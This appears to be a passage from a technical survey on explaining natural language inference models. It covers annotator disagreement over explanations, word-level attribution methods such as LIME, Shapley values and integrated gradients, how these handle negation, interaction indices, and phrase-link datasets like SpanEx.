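People who agree on a label often give different reasons for it. In *LITEX* (2025), a trained annotator sorted the written explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict, missing information and world knowledge. For 61% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailments, 57% for contradictions and 48% for neutral pairs. This fits the rule that an entailment may need several reasons. Annotators often gave only one of them.

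Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. One premise describes a man in an Alaska sweatshirt behind a counter, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a tank top. Two annotators each highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that he couldn't be wearing both, and the other that people in Alaska don't usually wear tank tops because it is cold. The second reason depends on "Alaska", which isn't among the shared highlights. A method that marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" would match both annotators' highlights perfectly without showing which reason, if either, explains the model's prediction.

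Annotators can also give the same reason for different labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two datasets made from MNLI pairs, where annotators chose the label themselves. In one pair, the premise is that a woman is preparing dinner, and the hypothesis is that she is making dessert. Two annotators pointed out that the premise doesn't mention dessert. One concluded that she might still be making it and chose "neutral", while the other chose "contradiction". e-SNLI can't show this kind of disagreement because its annotators explained a label they had been given.

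Annotators who agreed on a label also sometimes gave different reasons for it. When all four annotators chose the same label, two of their explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. Some of the variation came from personal habit. One annotator relied on knowledge of social norms and likely causes in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a shared category predicts similar wording better than a shared label does, though the differences in wording were small.

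A score against one person's highlights therefore depends partly on who did the highlighting. Suppose one annotator marks "sweatshirt" and "tank top", and another marks "Alaska" and "tank top". If "tank top" counts as one unit, an explanation that exactly matches the first annotator's highlights has an F1 of 1 against them but 0.5 against the second annotator's. Keeping only the words that both marked leaves "tank top", which doesn't explain the contradiction by itself. Combining all the marks merges two arguments, although each annotator made only one.

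When a sentence pair has several explanations, researchers can compare a method's output with each one and keep the best match, as *LITEX* does for reasons written by language models. The e-SNLI training pairs have only one explanation each, so they can't be scored this way. Taking the best match also makes chance matches more likely, so researchers need to score random highlights the same way, against the same number of explanations.

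## Importance scores for single words

Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and attention weights each give every word in the premise and hypothesis a score for a single prediction. They can score the same "not" very differently because each measures something different about the model.

### How each method computes a score

Leave-one-out deletes one word and records how far the model's score for a label falls. If $N$ is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the score when the model receives only the words in $S$, then word $i$ gets

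$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Occlusion is a close variant that replaces each word in turn with a blank token instead of deleting it. Either method needs only eleven runs of the model for a sentence pair with ten words in total, one on the full pair and one for each word.

LIME deletes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. In the version that Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, uses, the scores are the values of $\phi$ that minimise

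$$\sum_n \pi(z_n)\left[v(z_n) - \phi_0 - \phi \cdot z_n\right]^2 + \alpha \lVert \phi \rVert^2.$$

Here $z_n$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words remain in the $n$-th copy, $\pi(z_n)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the last term keeps the scores small.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The words are the players, and the model's score is what they win:

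$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

If the $n$ words are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when word $i$ is added. The scores of all the words add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

An exact calculation needs every subset of the words in a sentence, and each extra word doubles the number of subsets. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, therefore calculated exact values only for sentences of up to 15 tokens, the longest of which have 32,768 subsets. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, and Delaunay used 512.

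Gradient methods delete nothing. They measure how much the score would change if one coordinate of a word's vector changed very slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros, to the real input $x$. With $f$ as the model's score, coordinate $j$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + t(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

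Simpler methods use the gradient at the real input alone. Saliency takes its absolute value, and input × gradient multiplies it by the input.

A word's vector has hundreds of coordinates, so the user still has to combine their scores into one. Averaging the scores keeps their signs, but positive and negative values can cancel out. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is never negative, so it shows how strongly a word mattered but not in which direction.

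Attention weights need no extra computation, because the network already computes them to set how much each token's vector takes from every other token. But the weights don't show what later layers do with that information. On BERT classifiers for film reviews and news, Eggen and colleagues found that raw attention weights did notably worse than SHAP, a common implementation of Shapley values. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that averaging over a model's attention heads is unreliable. They used deletions to learn how much each head should count, and the resulting scores matched those from methods that need many deletions for every explanation.

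*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a weakness in both gradients and deletions. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but people usually want to know how removing the word would change the output. Deletion measures that directly, but on text unlike anything the model trained on. Negation makes the weakness of gradients obvious. Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, observed that gradient methods often underestimate the importance of "not", although deleting it can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

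### Two negations in one pair

Suppose both sentences are "John did not visit the museum." The model's score is +1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction, and the two "not"s are the only players, so every other word stays in place. A model that compares the sentences' polarities scores +1 when both "not"s are present or both are removed, and −1 when only one is present.

There are two orders in which to add the words. If the premise's "not" comes first, the score goes from 1 to −1. If it comes second, the score goes from −1 back to 1. Its Shapley value is therefore

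$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (-1)\right) = 0.$$

The other "not" gets 0 in the same way, although removing either one reverses the label. The two scores must add up to the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither, which is 0. Because the words play identical roles, their scores must also be equal, so each is 0. A list of single-word scores cannot show an effect that belongs to the pair.

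Leave-one-out gives each "not" a score of 2. LIME, without the term that shrinks its scores, gives each a score between 0 and 2. The score is 0 if all four versions of the pair have equal weight, and it approaches 2 as the weight of the version with neither "not" approaches 0. Whether negation looks important therefore depends on the user's choice of $\pi$.

Integrated gradients can give 0 as well. Let $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to 1 as the two "not"s fade in, and let the score be $(1-2a)(1-2b)$, which matches all four values above. Along the straight line $a = b = t$, the score for the first "not" is

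$$\int_0^1 -2(1-2t)\,dt = 0,$$

while the plain gradient at the end of the line is 2.

The table compares this model with three others on the same pair. It lists the premise's "not" first in the last two columns.

| Model | Score with neither, premise's, hypothesis's, both | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares polarities | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Ignores negation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
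| Reads only the hypothesis's "not" | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 and −2 | 0 and −2 |
| Answers "entailment" only if both have "not" | −1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Shapley values can't distinguish the model that handles negation correctly from the one that ignores it. Leave-one-out can, but it gives the correct model the same scores as the model in the last row, which would label two identical affirmative sentences a contradiction. Both methods accurately describe the third model, which uses one word as a shortcut, by giving that word the whole −2.

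If the premise has no "not", adding "not" to the hypothesis changes the output from 1 to −1 in both the model that compares polarities and the shortcut model. Leave-one-out and Shapley values both give the word a score of −2 for each model. This score is accurate for both models, because their answers depend on that word. But it doesn't show that negating the premise too would change the answer of the model that compares polarities and not that of the shortcut model.

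Scoring more words doesn't necessarily help. Suppose "museum" in the premise is scored too, and the model that compares the sentences answers "neutral", with a score of 0, when the word is missing. Adding "museum" then raises the score from 0 to 1 if it is added before "not", and lowers it from 0 to −1 if it is added after. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0, the same as in the shortcut model, which never uses the word. The value for "not" is −1 in the model that compares the sentences and −2 in the shortcut model, so both explanations would highlight only "not". Leave-one-out does better here, giving "museum" −1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

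### Matching the words that people mark

The first experiments on NLI tested whether such scores pick out the words that people would mark. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on SNLI that encodes the two sentences separately and then links them with attention. Its accuracy was about 81%. They tried LIME, Anchors and an attention threshold. Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change, and the threshold method marks words whose attention weight exceeds a set value. They scored each method against the set of words that at least one e-SNLI annotator had marked.

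| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every word | 31% | 52% | – |
| Attention | 20% | 40% | 0.01 |
| Attention, with extra training | 22% | 58% | – |
| Anchors | 27% | 58% | 10 |
| LIME | 54% | 62% | 64 |
| Tagger trained on human highlights | 56% | 65% | 0.02 |

The first row follows from the precision that Thorne and colleagues report for marking every word, which is 18.5% in the premise and 35.2% in the hypothesis. Plain attention did worse than this baseline in both sentences. Only LIME and the trained tagger beat the baseline in the premise.

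The extra training rewarded the classifier for concentrating its attention on a few words, with at least one in each sentence. In neutral pairs, however, it was supposed to mark nothing in the premise, which is e-SNLI's rule for annotators. Part of the improvement therefore comes from teaching the model the format of the highlights, and we learn little from that about how it reached its predictions. The tagger had the best scores, but it tended to mark common words such as "man", "woman" and "dog" whatever the pair was about.

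Thorne and colleagues ran LIME and Anchors twice on each pair, once changing only the premise and once changing only the hypothesis. On the museum pair with two negations, neither run would remove both "not"s. LIME would then give each a score of about 2, as leave-one-out does, and no input would show that the two cancel out. Thorne and colleagues concluded that explanations for NLI should compare words in pairs across the sentences.

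Kim and colleagues had annotators tag the roles that words play in 2,100 MNLI pairs, 700 for each label. In entailments, "match" marks the premise words needed to infer the hypothesis. In contradictions, "conflict" marks the critical words that clash, including any relevant negation but not words that both sentences repeat. In neutral pairs, "mismatch" marks what the premise doesn't support, such as "about sports" when the premise is only that someone enjoyed talking to you.

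The table shows how often the highest-scoring word had the right tag, using a BERT classifier. The last column gives the number of times each method had to run the model.

| Method | Conflict | Match | Mismatch | Runs per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.9% | 59.3% | 53.7% | – |
| Saliency | 70.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 55.9% | 86.8% | 65.2% | 300 |
| LIME | 63.7% | 90.5% | 73.5% | 5,000 |
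| Leave-one-out | 60.1% | 95.0% | 65.3% | 40 |
| SE-NLI | 75.0% | 96.5% | 81.7% | 1 |

Saliency, the simplest method here, beat LIME on two of the three tags with a single run. To train their own method, SE-NLI, Kim and colleagues deleted 20 random stretches of text from each pair and found the deletion that most lowered the probability of a given label. They then trained extra output layers on the classifier to identify the deleted words. Once trained, SE-NLI needs no deletions, and it still did better than leave-one-out.

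Some of this may come from SE-NLI learning what a contradiction usually looks like. Kim and colleagues trained another version separately from the NLI task, using the same deletions as its training signal. For the premise "I don't know um do you do a lot of camping" and the hypothesis "I know exactly," this version gave a high score to "camping", which conflicts with nothing, while the version that shared the classifier's layers did not score it highly. They also deleted the highest-scoring words from 2,000 contradictions, and accuracy fell fastest when SE-NLI had chosen the words. That is better evidence of faithfulness than the tags, although a method trained to predict the effect of deletions has an advantage in a deletion test.

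### Why the rankings disagree

No method wins every comparison. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested six of them on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, with three types of model. They measured five properties:

- how well the scores match human highlights
- whether the scores reveal how confident the model is
- how quickly performance falls when the highest-scoring words are masked
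- whether models with similar internal activations on an input get similar scores
- whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model get similar scores

They rescaled each result to between 0 and 1 and averaged the results. The table gives some of the averages for e-SNLI. The convolutional network is an older design that processes short runs of neighbouring words.

| Method | BERT | Convolutional network | LSTM |
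|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Input × gradient, average | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

On e-SNLI, every method beat random scores, but on the much longer film reviews, occlusion scored 0.32 on BERT, below the 0.52 for random scores. LIME's first place on BERT calls for some caution because the ranking averages five properties, giving agreement with human highlights as much weight as faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling are slower and considerably less faithful than gradient methods.

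The choice between the L2 norm and the average changed the result for input × gradient more than switching to another method often did. The same happened in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test. They trained multilingual models on English MNLI and compared the scores of English words with those of their translations in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The first column of figures below gives the average correlation. The last gives agreement with human highlights on e-SNLI, which would be 1 if every word people highlighted ranked above every word they didn't.

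| Method | Agreement across translations | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Layer activation, L2 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
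| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

LIME had the best average for BERT in the earlier study but has the lowest agreement across translations in this table. Zaman and Belinkov take the first column as a measure of faithfulness and recommend input × gradient with the L2 norm. The result for layer activation is a reason to doubt that the column measures faithfulness. Layer activation scores 0.70 even though it only measures the size of a word's vector in one layer and doesn't use the prediction, so it can't show which label a word supports. Translated words can have vectors of similar size for reasons unrelated to the label.

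The test's results also depend on how well the model performs in each language. When Zaman and Belinkov repeated the test in Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the correlations averaged across all methods fell from 0.36–0.41 to 0.14–0.27, and the models' accuracy was also lower.

### Decoder language models

Most of these studies used BERT or older networks. Decoder models, the design behind current chatbots, read text from left to right and normally answer by writing. In November 2026, Delaunay tested word scores on decision models, a new kind of decoder model that returns a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass. The main experiment used Tev1-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters and an accuracy of 86% on e-SNLI. It covered 100 inputs, some from e-SNLI and some from artificial clinical notes. These are the e-SNLI results for the usual three labels:

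| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top words that people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 | 0.28 | 59.1% |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.29 | 57.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.66 | 0.26 | 56.5% |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.53 | 21.6% |

All three methods did far better than chance, and the differences between them were small. The sample was also small, and the averages combine pairs with and without negation.

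Delaunay also tested the methods on cases where the correct explanation was known, by prompting four decision models to classify a harmless medical note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Whenever a model followed this instruction, every method ranked the code word first. Other prompts included two code words, either of which was enough to make the note urgent. When a note contained both, deleting one hardly changed the probability, and only 71% of the two words that leave-one-out ranked highest were code words, compared with 89% for LIME and 100% for KernelSHAP.

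KernelSHAP gives each word half the credit whether either word is enough or both are required, so it can't show which rule was used. Leave-one-out can, because deleting one word removes the whole effect only if both are required. None of Delaunay's prompts used the rule that corresponds to negation, in which the answer changes only when exactly one of the two words is present. With both words present, Shapley values would give each of them 0.

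Results on ordinary decoder models are weaker. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attention, several gradient methods and others on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The tasks were sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. Earlier tests had let methods with higher average scores keep more words, so Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of words. Most methods then beat random scores only when more than half the words were kept. In the test that removes important words from short sentiment sentences, random scores beat every method on one model and every method except Huang and Chan's own on the other.

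In one negative film review, the decisive phrase was "very little positive". Most methods marked "positive" or a word near it, which would suggest that the model classified the review as negative because of a word of praise. Huang and Chan's method marked all three words, but a reader would still have to guess from the separate highlights that "little" reverses "positive".

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) gives a reason not to trust a highlight just because several methods agree on it. Xie scored features inside a language model instead of input words, then compared the scores with measured effects on the output. The attribution methods agreed strongly with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects. The methods also detected sentiment that Xie had inserted into a text far better than sentiment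 that Xie had removed. They could have a similar problem with neutral NLI pairs, whose label often depends on something the premise leaves out.

### Where single-word scores are enough

Word scores work best when a model relies on one word, as a hypothesis-only model does when it predicts "contradiction" because of "Nobody". Leave-one-out, Shapley values and gradients then all correctly give the premise words scores of zero. Someone looking for shortcuts in a large dataset could compute saliency for every pair in about the time it takes to run the model, then examine the words that repeatedly score high. Even KernelSHAP is now fast enough to use on models that answer in one pass. Delaunay's fastest models needed between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds for an explanation based on 512 subsets.

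Comparing a word's scores across related pairs can reveal more than any one highlight. For example, the "not" in the hypothesis "John did not visit the museum" has one leave-one-out score with an affirmative premise and another with a negative premise. For the model that compares polarities, the scores are −2 and +2. For the shortcut model, both are −2. The change of sign in the first model's score shows that the effect of this "not" depends on the premise. Computing both scores for a model takes just four runs, one for each museum pair.

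This only works if the method keeps the sign. In the simplified model with $a$ and $b$, the gradient for the hypothesis's "not" also changes from −2 to +2, but its L2 norm is 2 in both cases, as it is for the shortcut model. Input × gradient looked much better with the L2 norm in both Atanasova and colleagues' comparison and Zaman and Belinkov's, but here the norm removes the only difference between a model that compares the sentences and one that doesn't.

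## Explanations that link words and phrases across the two sentences

Single-word scores go wrong on the pair with two negations because the effect of each "not" depends on the other. An interaction measures that dependence. If $v$ is the model's score when only some of the words are present, the interaction between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij} = v(\text{both}) - v(i \text{ only}) - v(j \text{ only}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

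If each word adds the same amount to the score whether or not the other word is present, the terms cancel and the interaction is zero.

Suppose both sentences are "John did not visit the museum." The model that compares polarities scores 1 (entailment) when both "not"s are present or both are absent, and −1 (contradiction) when only one is present, so the interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The shortcut model uses only the hypothesis's "not" and scores −1 when it is present and 1 when it is absent, so the interaction is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.

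*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) scores both single words and pairs. A word's own score is its effect when it is added to an input with none of the other players, and the pair's score is the interaction. For the model that compares polarities, each "not" scores −2 and the pair scores +4. These add up to 0, the difference between the model's score with both words and with neither. They also explain why each "not" had a Shapley value of 0, which is its own −2 plus half of the pair's 4.

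The index also helps when only the hypothesis is negative. Suppose the premise is "John visited the museum" and the hypothesis is "John did not visit the museum." The players are "museum" in the premise and "not" in the hypothesis. As before, the model that compares the sentences predicts "neutral" (0) without "museum". For this model, the index gives "museum" 1, "not" 0 and the pair −2. For the shortcut model, it gives "museum" 0, "not" −2 and the pair 0. Shapley values highlighted only "not" in both models. The new scores show that in the model that compares the sentences, "not" has no effect unless the sentences concern the same visit, in which case it changes entailment to contradiction.

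### Longer sentences

With more than two players, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The index therefore adds the words in random order, computes the interaction given the words that came before both $i$ and $j$, and averages over all orders. For $n$ words, this comes to

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}},$$

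where $\delta_{ij}(T)$ is the interaction when the words in $T$ are also present.

Averaging can obscure an effect that depends on three words. The rule $r = m\,p_1p_2$ multiplies three factors, and all three vary if the players are the two "not"s and the premise's "museum". The table gives the scores for a model that follows the rule, including those from an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, which treats the pair as a single player when ordering the words.

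| Index | "Museum" | Each "not" | "Museum" with either "not" | The two "not"s | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 4/3 | – |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to triples | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Older index, pairs | – | – | 0 | 2 | – |

The middle row describes the model best. Once the events match, one negation lowers the output by 2, and having both adds 4 back. The first row spreads that 4 equally over the three pairs, and in the last row the links between "museum" and the negations disappear. Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer their index partly because its scores always add up to the change in the model's output, which the older index doesn't guarantee. But scores for pairs can add up correctly without showing that a rule depends on three words together.

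### The cost of exact interactions

Twenty words form only 190 pairs, but computing an exact average requires running the model on every subset of the words. This takes 1,024 runs for a sentence pair with ten words and more than a million for one with twenty.

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using integrated gradients to select a few influential words, then computing interactions only among those. They tested this on a sentiment classifier and a question-answering model. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed," the interaction that captured the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the sentiment score. In the question-answering model, they found an interaction between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the passage, which resembles matching a hypothesis to a premise. However, integrated gradients can give both "not"s in the museum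 pair a score of 0, so the selection step could discard the words whose interaction decides the label.

Newer methods run the model on a sample of subsets and train a faster model to imitate it. ProxySPEX, from 2025, uses decision trees for this, but the time it needs to extract interactions can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which extracts the interactions exactly in time proportional to the size of the trees. It can also estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and than KernelSHAP-IQ, an accurate but slow method based on regression. In one example, it used 2,048 runs of a model to explain how the model matched a picture to a caption.

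Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 players, which include many SNLI sentence pairs. The correction may matter particularly for negation. A decision tree normally splits on one word at a time, so two "not"s whose separate effects average out to zero are among the hardest word pairs for it to find.

### Integrated Hessians, bivariate Shapley and word groups

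Integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice. They first compute a word's attribution, then measure how much each of the other words contributed to it. Bivariate Shapley restricts the usual Shapley average for one word to subsets that contain a second word. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compute Bivariate Shapley in both directions and average the two scores.

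The next table shows the results of these methods on the sentence pair with two negations, using the four simple models from the discussion of single-word scores. Where there are three numbers, they are for the premise's "not", the hypothesis's "not" and the two together. For integrated Hessians, the score changes smoothly as each "not" is gradually added.

| Model | Shapley–Taylor | Integrated Hessians | Bivariate Shapley, pair |
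|---|---|---|---|
| Compares polarities | −2, −2, 4 | −1, −1, 2 | 1 |
| Ignores negation | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Reads only the hypothesis's "not" | 0, −2, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | −0.5 |
| Answers "entailment" only if both have "not" | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 |

Integrated Hessians distinguish the four models but count half of each interaction as the effect of single words. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. They also note that the method needs second derivatives, which vanish in standard ReLU networks and take a lot of computation in large ones. Bivariate Shapley measures how important one word is when the other is present, so it gives the shortcut model a nonzero score for a pair of words that don't interact. It also gives the model that compares polarities the same score as the model in the last row.

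On real text, different methods can give very different explanations. *Faith-Shap* (2022) reports an example from a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". Shapley–Taylor, the older Shapley index and the paper's own index all ranked "blown" and "away" as the strongest pair. Integrated Hessians ranked a pair of punctuation marks first, which is a poor explanation for a reader, though this is only one review.

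Baniecki and colleagues propose measuring how each word changes a second word's attribution while the second word stays in place. With Shapley values, this splits the score of 0 for each "not" into −2 for the word itself and +2 from its partner. The method also works with attribution methods that use a model's internal computations. They tried it on Gemma 3 with prompts in which people had labelled two to four interacting pairs, some involving negation. They call this a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and they didn't test whether the links were faithful.

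None of these methods favours links between the premise and the hypothesis over links inside one sentence. Word-group masks search both sentences for related words and learn which groups matter to a prediction. But as Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out, a group can contain words from anywhere in a sentence, so it may not form a phrase that makes sense to a reader.

### The links that people draw

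Ray Choudhury and colleagues wanted explanations that connect whole phrases, so they had people mark these links. Their dataset, SpanEx, contains 7,071 sentence pairs, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Three professional annotators worked on each pair after practising on 200 pairs from each source. They saw the correct label, which limited the relations they could use.

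| Relation | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "two young children", "two kids" | Any label |
| Antonym | "one tan girl", "a boy" | At least one in every contradiction, and only there |
| Hypernym, broader phrase in the hypothesis | "French dinner", "dinner" | Any label, but typical of entailment |
| Hypernym, broader phrase in the premise | "a couple", "two married people" | Neutral pairs and some contradictions |
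| Unmatched phrase | "to catch a stick" | In the hypothesis, a sign of a neutral pair |

The annotators first linked the longest phrases that stood in one of these relations, then the smallest parts of those phrases that still did. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking," they would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking", then "women" to "men" and "running" to "walking". A program added links between identical words and marked whatever the annotators had left unlinked.

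The annotators often linked different words and phrases. The table compares the links they drew by hand in SNLI. Exact matching requires two links to have all the same words at each end, and loose matching requires them to share at least one word at each end. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for the type of relation.

| Links | Marked by all three | Marked by only one | Kappa |
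|---|---|---|---|
| Words, exact | 11% | 54% | 0.86 |
| Words, loose | 20% | 45% | 0.69 |
| Phrases, exact | 24% | 52% | 0.85 |
| Phrases, loose | 65% | 11% | 0.72 |

For FEVER, kappa was between 0.71 and 0.92, but this covers only the links that all three annotators drew, and the label left them few relations to choose from. In an entailment, two linked phrases had to be synonyms, or the broader phrase had to be in the hypothesis. The annotators agreed well on the type of link but much less on which words to link.

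To find out whether models use the same links, Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned six BERT and RoBERTa models. They deleted the words in each type of link and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted label, divided by the number of words changed. One baseline deleted a random phrase from each sentence. The other was half random, with one phrase from the human annotations and one random phrase from the other sentence. These are the average drops on SNLI for the relations that should matter most to each label:

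| Label and relation | Linked words | Linked phrases | Half-random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, antonym | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral, broader in premise | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Entailment, broader in hypothesis | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment, synonym | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

For contradictions and neutral pairs, the human links beat both baselines. Links also tended to matter more to the models when more annotators had drawn them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models reason in much the same way as the annotators.

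For entailment, however, the half-random baseline scored higher than the human links. A likely reason is that deleting both ends of a match removes a claim along with its support. Take the premise "A woman is walking outside" and the hypothesis "A person is walking." Without "woman" and "person", the rest of the hypothesis still matches the rest of the premise. Deleting "woman" from the premise and "walking" from the hypothesis leaves "person" unsupported. The low score for the human links may therefore reflect the test more than the models. In the sufficiency test, the human links for entailment did better than both baselines.

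The result for contradictions is also weaker evidence of joint reasoning than it looks. Deleting two words and recording the total drop doesn't measure their interaction. In the pair about the man inspecting a uniform, a model that answers "contradiction" because of "sleeping" alone would show a large drop when "inspects" and "sleeping" are deleted together, even though "inspects" contributed nothing. The half-random baseline only partly guards against this, because its human-chosen phrase may come from a different link. Deleting each word separately as well would give all four terms needed to compute the interaction, which would be zero for this model.

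### What an "antonym" link leaves out

For the premise "John did not visit the museum" and the hypothesis "John visited the museum," an annotator could draw an antonym link between "did not visit the museum" and "visited the museum". This link shows what the negation applies to only in that one phrase contains both "not" and the words it negates. The same antonym relation would link "girl" and "boy", so it does not show that "not" produced the conflict.

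Ray Choudhury and colleagues say that their antonym relation covers both negation and alternation in MacCartney and Manning's system. In that system, putting "not" in front of both phrases preserves the negation relation but not alternation, so knowing only that two words are antonyms isn't enough to predict the result.

The rules work less well when the negation is outside the linked words. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers," and the natural single-word link is from "plants" to "flowers". The broader word is in the premise, a relation that never occurs in SpanEx's SNLI entailments. An annotator could still link the whole phrases, because "not holding plants" is narrower than "not holding flowers". But a link between the nouns alone could not record that "not" reversed their relation. This hardly matters for SNLI, where few pairs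 contain two negations, but it would matter for every MoNLI pair with "not".

When two negations cancel, the scheme hides both inside one of the linked phrases. For example, "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" would have a synonym link to "The cowboy fell off a horse," but the link wouldn't show how the negations cancel. An interaction score between the two negations could at least show that the model had combined them.

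### Grouping attention links into phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also built a method that finds phrase pairs in a model without deleting any words:

1. Take the attention weights from one attention head in the last layer.
2. Keep only the weights between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis, and treat them as links in a network.
3. Divide the network into groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members have more links to each other than chance would produce.
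4. Join neighbouring words in each group into phrases, and pair each premise phrase with each hypothesis phrase.
5. Score each phrase pair by adding up the attention weights between its words.

One way to choose the head is to divide the final vector into as many slices as there are heads and pick the head whose slice contributes most to the predicted label. This assumes each slice comes from one head. But in BERT, later steps in the layer mix the outputs of all the heads, so the chosen head may not be the one that matters most.

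Keeping only the words in the three highest-scoring phrase pairs preserved the models' accuracy much better than the baselines did. But deleting those words lowered the predicted probability less than deleting the baselines' phrases did. The phrases were therefore often enough for a correct answer but often not necessary for one. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe the success as modest.

Some of the links they list look sensible, such as "One tan girl" with "a boy" in a contradiction, "ocean waves" with "beach" in an entailment and "girl" with "daughter" in a neutral pair. Others don't, such as "feeling" with "is" and "while" with "watches". They also count "hand" with "together" as an error, but many readers would accept that link, because the couple walk hand in hand in the premise and walk together in the hypothesis. These judgments are about plausibility, since nobody knows which links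 the model used. The method also doesn't identify how the linked phrases are related, so a strong link between "did not visit" and "visited" would look the same whether the model had detected the conflict or only matched the verb.

### Comparing single words, word pairs and phrase pairs

Sun and colleagues compared these three types of explanation on SNLI and FEVER, using BERT and BART, a model with a separate encoder and decoder. For each type, they computed scores from Shapley values, attention and a method based on integrated gradients, which gave twelve cases across the two models and two datasets. For phrase pairs, they grouped the word-pair scores with the Louvain algorithm.

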